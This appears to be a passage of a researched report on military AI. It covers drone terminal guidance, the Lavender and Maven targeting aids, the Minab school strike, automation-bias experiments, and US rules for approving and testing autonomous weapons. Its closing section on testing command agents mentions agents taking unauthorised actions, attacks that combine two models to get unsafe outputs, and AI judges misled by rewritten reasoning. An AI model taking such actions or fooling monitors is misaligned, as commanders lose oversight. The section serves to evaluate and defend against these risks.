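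An expert quoted by UNN goes further and says that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supply vehicles that Ukrainian units publicise. He and Zhluktenko may be describing the same attacks. Under the American definition, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a convoy and the software chooses which truck to hit, because the convoy is a specific target group. The weapon is autonomous if the operator sends it to a road to hit any truck it finds there, though a video of the strike would look the same.

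### Keeping to the operator's intent

The main argument for terminal guidance is that it carries out a decision a person has already made. Lipa and Bober had looked at the building, checked the map and chosen to attack. Jamming did not make their decision worse, and without the lock it would only have stopped them from carrying it out. An ordinary drone that loses its link may also crash somewhere nobody chose, with its explosives on board, and a unit that needs eight drones to hit a target instead of one or two leaves more stray explosives. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, and people do not usually say that they have lost control of it.

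This argument is strongest when the target has not changed since the operator last saw it. In the earlier example, a pilot who loses the link 1,500 metres from the target has no control for 60 seconds. In that time, a person can walk about 80 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel more than 800. A family could reach a building, or soldiers could leave it or raise a white flag. A drone that stores only an image of the building's wall would still fly towards it.

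The risk depends heavily on the place. If somebody passes a target every ten minutes on average, the chance that someone will arrive is about 10 per cent during 60 unobserved seconds, but less than 2 per cent during ten. In a field that someone crosses once a week, the chance in 60 seconds is about one in 10,000. A commander could therefore let drones lock on to guns well before impact in open country. In a town, the commander could require a fibre-optic drone or a lock shortly before impact, or forbid the attack. Software could enforce some of these rules by refusing to lock from too far away or by steering the drone into open ground if the link fails too early. Such rules would give the enemy a reason to put jammers in towns.

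The argument that the operator's intent is preserved is much weaker for a drone that searches for targets by itself. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 150 kilometres an hour takes 80 minutes to arrive, and the UNN expert warned that an error on such a flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. The operator may have intended to destroy military trucks on a particular road, but has not seen the trucks the drone will find there. The software has to determine which vehicles fit that description, and nobody can correct it.

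## Machine-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

In the war in Gaza, the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System to help assemble its lists of targets. Both are decision support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to people who then decide. Neither releases a weapon. A Ukrainian pilot using target lock, by contrast, chooses what to attack and has software complete the attack.

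### Recommending a target and approving it

Neither program counts as an autonomous weapon under the US directive, because each lists targets but cannot engage them. If an officer approves a name and a pilot bombs that person's house, the bomb is an ordinary weapon, even though a program chose the name. On paper, people have more control over these strikes than over a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because no strike happens until someone approves it.

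But approval gives little control if the person giving it cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that a human at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, and that focusing on that person draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. She distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems. For example, a map of known missile sites is descriptive, an estimate of where a launcher will be tomorrow is predictive, and advice to hit that launcher first is prescriptive. A commander who receives all three still makes the decision, but software has already shaped most of it.

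Suppose an analyst recorded a building as a barracks in 2018. Years later, planners ask for military sites in that province. The software finds the record, adds other intelligence, ranks the building against other targets and suggests a weapon. An imagery specialist confirms that a building stands at those coordinates. A targeteer, who matches weapons to targets, estimates the damage. A lawyer considers whether the target is military and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The commander approves the attack, and a crew launches a missile.

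These look like several separate checks, but they are separate only if the people making them use different information. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are out of date, and each of three reviewers would notice 80 per cent of such errors by looking at fresh evidence. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss an error is:

**0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent**

They would probably catch all 20, but they will miss them all if all three rely on the record itself. The lawyer may then give advice that would be sound only if the barracks were still there.

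### Lavender in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine. According to the text reproduced by Progressive Hub, it relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

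According to Fortune's summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The dataset reportedly included some civil defence workers. If the developers treated them as examples of militants, the program would have learned to give high scores to people who behave like rescue workers.

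The sources said the army knew that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The figure makes most sense as the share of marked people who were militants. It cannot be the share of everyone scored whom Lavender classified correctly, because wrongly marking a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people would have produced a list of some 200,000. On a list of 37,000, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

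Early in the war, officers had general approval to adopt the lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One source said the human role was often a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. Another, quoted by Common Dreams, said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

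At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours. But the time spent matters less than what the officer checks. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women. Checking only the target's sex would catch those ten mistakes and miss the other 90, however long the check took.

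Lavender was one of several systems. +972 had reported that another, Habsora, identified buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, a third, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to a family. A mistake by Lavender could therefore also endanger the relatives of the person it marked.

According to Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the military said the computer's data were only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. The magazine's sources also said that an officer authorised each bombing, so the disagreement is about how much that officer knew and checked.

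In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin dispute the 20-second figure. They judge the early reports of reviews lasting seconds to be "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by The Washington Post, and think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Even if they are right, Lavender's recommendations could have led to many wrongful attacks, because somebody has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. Suppose a cut-off of 90 marks 1,000 people, of whom 50 are not militants, and lowering it to 80 adds another 1,000, of whom 200 are not. The error rate rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent with no change to the software. The commander who lowers the cut-off is exercising control and is responsible for the extra mistakes.

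Anonymous testimony and a general denial cannot establish how carefully officers checked. The army's records of how long each review took and how often officers rejected a name would be much better evidence.

### What Maven did in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, to help staff plan and coordinate operations. It also classifies possible targets and recommends weapons for them, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of Maven's use against Iran. Maven is used after the first intelligence reports and before the later reviews. Staff used to spend hours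 preparing a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

Before the war, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin. The comparison does not include how often either group chose the wrong target.

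US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. In March, Livingstone reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The 156 were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg's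 investigation puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

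In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with many others, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

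Another group might have checked the site independently. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Their reviews were routine but not mandatory, and included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams and cut Centcom's from ten people to one. The teams did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve them in planning. The officials did not know whether such a review would have raised doubts. A reviewer would have had a good chance of seeing a school only by comparing the site with a recent photograph instead of relying on the database.

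The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission judged that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school.

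The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, officials said that the report had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections, though the Pentagon said publicly that the inquiry was still under way. Bills in both houses of Congress would require it to hand over the report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

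Until the Pentagon publishes its report, most of what is known about AI's part in the strike rests on officials who spoke anonymously.

| Question about the strike | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did Maven process the site? | Yes, according to officials involved in the inquiry |
| Did staff rely on it too much? | Some at Centcom did, according to the same officials |
| Did AI mistake the school for a base in an image? | No public account claims this; the database was already wrong |
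| Did software make the final decision? | No evidence that it did; retired General David Petraeus believes that a person did |
| How long did people spend reviewing the site? | Unknown |
| Would the strike have happened without Maven? | Unknown |

The wrong record behind the Minab strike was years older than the war, and a cell working from paper files could have made the same mistake. According to Livingstone, several former officials blamed data that people had curated and allowed to go stale. But a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent image, and staff might have checked for stale data themselves if they had not expected software to catch it. The evidence supports calling Minab a failure of the whole human-machine team, but not the claim that an AI chose to bomb a school.

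### Testing automation bias with pictures of aircraft

In the largest experiment on how readily people accept a machine's advice in national-security decisions, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each picture.

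After participants gave an answer, they usually received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

They switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers scored each person's experience with AI on an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and use. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

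People who got every practice question wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those who got every question right. Telling people that the adviser was well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points overall.

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do little better than chance have good reason to listen to an adviser. The curve is therefore good evidence that experience changes how much people rely on AI, but weaker evidence of how much of that reliance is mistaken.

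Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured mistakes more directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. They also estimated the rates for only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for differences such as practice scores, and got 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

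The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's reliability. They switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Pilots in the dogfighting programme needed this kind of calibrated trust. The study cannot show that West Point's teaching caused it, because the cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

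Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that ignoring good advice is a more common problem than following bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the study may have counted cadets as rejecting advice when they were already right and kept their answer. Its total of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly the number of easier rounds that should have included AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

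### How far the experiments apply to a targeting cell

The experiments differ from a targeting cell in ways that probably make their results too optimistic. Participants answered before they saw the advice, so they had their own opinion to defend, but staff who receive a ready-made list may never form one. The advice in the experiments was also wrong half the time, whereas a system in daily use is usually right. An earlier research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies.

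Other differences might make the experiments too pessimistic. Real targeting staff are trained specialists who work in teams and often have more than ten seconds. They also know that lives depend on the answer, whereas the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with a working targeting cell, so the cadets' 8 per cent should not serve as an estimate of how often such a cell would accept a wrong target.

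The experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, the error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. The cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiments could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The error that officials described at Minab was largely one of omission, because staff thought Maven would warn them about stale intelligence and it did not. Training people to question recommendations will not help much if they also treat the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something has checked.

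### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, weeks after announcing the Minab inquiry, the Pentagon approved the revised targeting manual, which describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. It did not tell the public, and Bloomberg revealed the changes in June in an article carried by NDTV. The manual is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. A spokesperson said the revision came from a process lasting several years, and it is unclear whether any of it reflects the war with Iran.

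The manual's new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", and predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The manual warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". The manual calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

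A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This would be accurate even if a commander approved a list of 1,000 recommended targets with a single signature. The strike on the school at Minab could also have met this standard, since all the public evidence suggests that people approved it.

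### Does a faster system leave more time for judgment?

Supporters argue that these tools take over routine work and leave people free to think. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that new AI agents would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. Critics argue that the pace of targeting leaves no time for judgment. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

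Either side can be right, depending on what an army does with the time it saves. Suppose a cell has ten people who each work eight hours a day, which gives it 4,800 minutes. Preparing a target by hand takes 60 minutes, and software reduces this to two. Whatever remains is available for review:

**review time per target = (4,800 ÷ number of targets) − preparation time**

| Preparation | Targets a day | Review time for each |
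|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 36 minutes |
| With software | 50 | 94 minutes |
| With software | 126 | 36 minutes |
| With software | 500 | 7.6 minutes |
| With software | 1,000 | 2.8 minutes |

If the number of targets stays at 50, the software more than doubles the time for judgment. Alternatively, the cell could review two and a half times as many targets as carefully as before. At 1,000 targets, the time for each falls by more than 90%, even though the software works just as well. The time falls further if the army also cuts staff. Centcom has one specialist in civilian harm left, who would have 29 seconds per target to review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day.

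US forces did not have to review all 1,000 first-day targets on the day itself, because planners can examine a fixed site months in advance. The last row therefore does not describe what happened before the Iran war. Patriot crews have to decide in seconds because a missile is approaching, but planners have no such reason to hurry when a building has been in a database for years. The administration wanted to act quickly to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That may justify launching many strikes at once, but it does not explain why nobody had checked an old record beforehand.

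Suppose a full check against recent images takes 15 minutes and always detects when a site's use has changed. At 1,000 targets, the cell has 2,800 minutes for review, enough for 186 full checks. If 20 records are out of date and the cell picks targets to check at random, it will find about four of them. Attacks on the other 814 targets wait if each one needs a full check first, but go ahead if people only monitor.

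Software could also help with the checking. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Several targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps. Suppose such a tool correctly flags 16 of the 20 stale records and mistakenly flags 50 sound ones. The cell can fully check all 66 in 990 minutes and would find 16 errors instead of four.

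That is a large improvement, and AI's involvement at Minab is not a good reason to reject it. But four stale records remain among the 934 targets the tool did not flag, and reviewers now have a reason to assume those targets are safe. In its remaining 1,810 minutes, the cell can fully check 120 of them, which would find, on average, less than one of the four stale records. To find the rest, the commander would need more reviewers, more time or a shorter list.

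## How the United States approves and tests autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced a 2012 version and does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires testing for all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers and, for some autonomous ones, two rounds of approval by senior officials. The directive does not apply to the Maven Smart System, which only recommends targets, but it covers most of the missiles and drones that might strike those targets.

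The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a flowchart that shows which weapons need senior approval, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the revision did not radically change the directive and was an inadequate response to the risks.

### Which weapons need senior approval

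Take the loitering munition that hunts enemy radars. Whether it needs senior approval depends on how the military intends to use it.

| Version of the munition | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects each radar | No | It is semi-autonomous in every mode |
| The operator can also send it to search a valley for radars | Yes | One of its modes is autonomous |
| It defends a staffed base against a sudden drone attack, and an operator can stop it | No | The directive exempts supervised local defence against equipment |
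| It defends the base by attacking the people who launch the drones | Yes | That exemption does not cover attacks on people |
| It jams radars without damaging them | No | The directive exempts non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

The exemption for base defence exists because missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. But it also seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode. A new weapon like the one that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 could therefore enter service without senior approval, though it would still need testing and a legal review.

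The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is also broad. It lets software find targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as an operator selects the target. Ukraine's target locks would qualify, and so would the YFQ-44A drone fighter as the Air Force describes it.

The military service that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about whether it is exempt and must document its reasons. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to clarify who is responsible for this decision. The request is reasonable because a service in a hurry has a motive to describe its weapon as exempt. The directive bars commanders from later using an exempt weapon in a way that would have needed approval.

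### What the senior officials check

Before the Army can begin formal development of the version that can search a valley, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They examine the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review.

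They also check that the munition stays within the limits its commander sets. If the commander allows attacks until 16:00 and the munition needs 30 seconds to dive, it can attack a radar it finds at 15:58. If it finds one ten seconds before 16:00, it must break off or request new instructions from the operator.

The second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research among the reviewers. By then the Army must have demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase whose meaning diplomats in Geneva dispute. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the display must clearly show what the operator needs to do, what the weapon will do by itself, and what state it is in. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003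 needed this information. The Army must also certify that operators have been trained, and it must monitor changes in how and where people use the munition.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, but it does not specify how many mistakes are acceptable. Some flexibility makes sense, because an error rate that is tolerable for a weapon in the open sea might be too high in a town. But it also means that two groups of officials could follow the same rules and apply very different standards.

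The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review.

Little is publicly known about how the procedure works in practice. In 2019 congressional researchers found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When campaigners raised the question in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and it must also be notified of any waiver.

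### Has the directive changed?

The White House's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive and ordered a yearly review. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* said the update might radically change American policy. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

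No revised directive or waiver appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or changed the policy without publishing it. The law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about a change within 30 days, but does not require it to tell the public. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules, but it may be out of date.

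### Testing the crew and the machine together

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, but leaves the design of those tests to others. A good test would directly measure whether crews can correct the machine's mistakes, an ability that Patriot's testers only assumed.

Suppose the Army takes 20 crews from ordinary units and gives them the same training future crews will get. In a simulator, the machine proposes 100 attacks to each crew, or 2,000 in all. The testers make 200 of these proposals wrong and don't tell the crews which. They divide the proposals equally among four conditions, so each condition has 50 wrong proposals and 450 correct ones. The results below are invented.

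| Condition | Mistakes the crews stopped (of 50) | Correct attacks the crews stopped (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture and working link | 44 | 14 |
| Picture arrives ten seconds late | 37 | 27 |
| New decoys among civilian vehicles | 31 | 81 |
| Updated software without new training | 28 | 9 |

Testers need to know both how many attacks crews stopped and how many mistaken attacks they let through. With the new decoys, crews stopped 112 attacks, compared with 58 in the easiest condition, but they also let through 19 mistaken attacks instead of 6. A report that counted only overrides would make the crews look more careful with the decoys. With the updated software, crews stopped fewer attacks, both mistaken and correct, which suggests that they were trusting the machine too much.

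Testers need to plant mistakes because natural ones are rare. A machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would make about ten mistakes in each condition. If the crews missed two, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. But planting makes mistakes five times as common as in service, which keeps crews alert, so the testers should add some long watches in which almost nothing goes wrong.

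Crews should not know in advance what will happen in a test. An opposing team could move decoys, switch off radars or park a radar beside a hospital whenever it thinks the crew is least prepared. The testers could cut the radio link without warning, including just after the operator presses abort. They would then check whether the munition did what its settings required and whether the operator had expected it. They could also pause the simulation and ask the operator what the munition will do next, which may expose a misunderstanding before it causes a mistake. They should record the reason for each override, because an operator who stops a bad attack by accident may not stop the next one.

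The 2,000 proposals are also worth less than 2,000 independent trials. If a crew misunderstands one mode, it may make the same mistake every time that mode appears. Statisticians allow for this with a number, r, that runs from 0 (a crew's results are unrelated) to 1 (they are all the same):

**effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per crew − 1) × r)**

If r is 0.1, the 20 crews provide the equivalent of about 183 independent trials. If 100 crews handled 20 proposals each, the total would still be 2,000, but they would provide the equivalent of about 690 independent trials. Testing more crews is therefore better than testing the same crews for longer, though finding and training them costs more.

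### Why rare mistakes need so many trials

A weapon that passes every trial may still fail in use. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers usually ask which value of *p* would make a clean record a one in 20 event. That means setting the expression equal to 0.05. When *p* is small, the answer is close to:

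**p = 3 ÷ n**

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, a figure called the 95 per cent upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials do not show it.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the trials can rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
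| 61,500 | Above about 1 in 20,500 |

The last row uses Patriot's rate of mistaken engagements per friendly sortie in 2003. To show that a replacement was safer by this measure, testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights past it without a mistake. At 100 a day, that would take 615 days.

If the weapon fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Requiring a perfect record would reject good weapons too. A weapon that fails in 0.5 per cent of trials fails half as often as the 1 per cent standard allows, but it has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A fairer test would be longer and allow a few failures.

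Simulators can run thousands of trials cheaply, and the directive encourages their use. Simulation results apply to the real weapon only as far as the simulator reproduces the conditions that would cause mistakes. Testers could run ten thousand simulated attacks without learning whether wet camouflage nets cause errors if the simulator didn't include wet nets.

### What updates and new surroundings do to the evidence

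The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the weapon will fight. Suppose the munition passed 300 trials, only 12 of them in snow. If the Army then sends it to an Arctic front, those 12 are the most relevant evidence, and they can rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent. The other 288 trials still help if snow makes little difference to the munition, but the testers would have to check that.

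A software update causes a similar problem, because the trials tested the old version. Almost all the evidence should still apply if engineers change only the colour of a menu, but the old results may be of little use in judging the new version if they retrain the part that recognises radars.

After initial operational testing, the directive requires developers to test each change to the weapon, confirm that it has not damaged critical safety features, and look for new operating states. The Pentagon's operational test office can order further tests of each new state. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need operational testing again.

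Full testing is expensive because the weapon's settings can be combined in so many ways. In the earlier example, adding a target-sharing function to the munition raised the number of combinations from 72 to 216. If one setting of the new function is "off", 144 of those combinations are new, and testing each one 300 times would take 43,200 trials. Testers would have to test the most dangerous combinations and argue that the others are similar enough to ones they have already tested.

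A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures it is expected to face, can also require a new senior review. But several small changes can add up to a substantial one. If each update alters a random 2 per cent of the munition's outputs, 20 updates would alter about a third of them. Officials could judge each update minor, even though the munition would end up behaving very differently from the one that passed the review.

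The directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly. Speed matters because a correction can arrive too late, as one did by a day at Dhahran in 1991. But each correction creates a new version to test, so developers have to plan for repeated testing from the start.

### Software written with AI

AI tools could increase the number of versions further. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed its September 2026 instruction on AI-generated code, "Accelerated Mission Software", on 31 August, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI tool writes. MeriTalk reports that this code must pass the same reviews and security tests as handwritten code, or similar ones, and that the rule also covers automated tests written by AI.

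Including the tests is sensible because an AI tool that writes both the code and the tests may repeat its mistakes. Suppose it confuses kilometres with nautical miles in the function that makes the munition turn back at the edge of its search box. If it makes the same mistake in the test, the faulty function will pass. A person who checks both against the original requirement is more likely to notice the error.

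Developers must also record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used. If engineers later discover that a model tends to make a particular mistake, they can use these records to find other software that may contain the same mistake.

The instruction is less useful for learned components, which need behavioural tests because they have no written rules to review. It also calls for reusing existing software where possible. This saves work, but a function that was reliable in one weapon may be dangerous in another, as Patriot's automatic-fire logic was after it was adapted from Safeguard.

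### Testing AI agents in military command

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses its own steps and tools to reach a goal. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, and Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* whether existing methods are adequate for it.

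Researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, most of them from Western military organisations, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind the established methods and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide its possible behaviour into classes and sample them | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
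| Testers can specify its inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The systems it connects to stay the same | New tools and other agents can join after testing |
| Repeated trials come from the same stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Test results stay valid until someone changes the system | The agent's stored memory changes its behaviour without a software update |
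| Its goal stays the same | The agent may reorder its priorities as events develop |
| Parts that work separately will work predictably together | Agents pass one another free-form messages, which can spread mistakes |
| A person can supervise it | It may act too quickly and unpredictably for an operator to follow |

The rule of three divided by *n* depends directly on the fourth and fifth assumptions. If an agent remembers its earlier tasks, it will be somewhat different in trial 300 than it was in trial 1, so 300 trials without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem.

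The paper cites an experiment on the seventh assumption in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models. Each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The result shows that testing each agent separately is not enough, but it does not give a failure rate for military agents because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

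Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims that testers can support. An army might not be able to show that a planning agent is safe in general, but it could show that the agent reliably proposes supply routes in one kind of operation. Testers would examine every step the agent took, not just its final plan, because the agent could take an unauthorised action and still produce a good plan. Separate software would block certain actions, such as giving a unit new orders without a commander's permission.

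Testing would continue after fielding. Testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it some of the information the working agent receives, and investigate when their answers differ. They could insert false reports into messages between agents to see how far the errors spread. When a new agent joins the group, they would test the whole group again. Evidence would expire under specified conditions, and a named person or office would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

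These proposals are sensible but mostly unproven. The paper's account of the weaknesses is based on how agents work, not on tests of a military system. Many of the methods come from preliminary research, and some have serious flaws. For example, one proposal is to have another AI model judge an agent's work. In a study the paper cites, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent when researchers rewrote agents' stated reasoning without changing their actions.

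The paper offers no remedies for the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the agent, but it warns that approval can become a "rubber stamp". It recommends measuring how often officers reject the agent's recommendations and recording why. If officers approved 90 per cent of recommendations in March and 99 per cent in September, however, the agent may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading them. Planted mistakes would be a better test. If the officers caught 18 of 20 planted mistakes in March and only five in September, they had become less careful.

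Directive 3000.09 would not require such a test for Agent Network as the Pentagon describes it, because, like Maven, it only offers recommendations.

### Fewer testers and a new command

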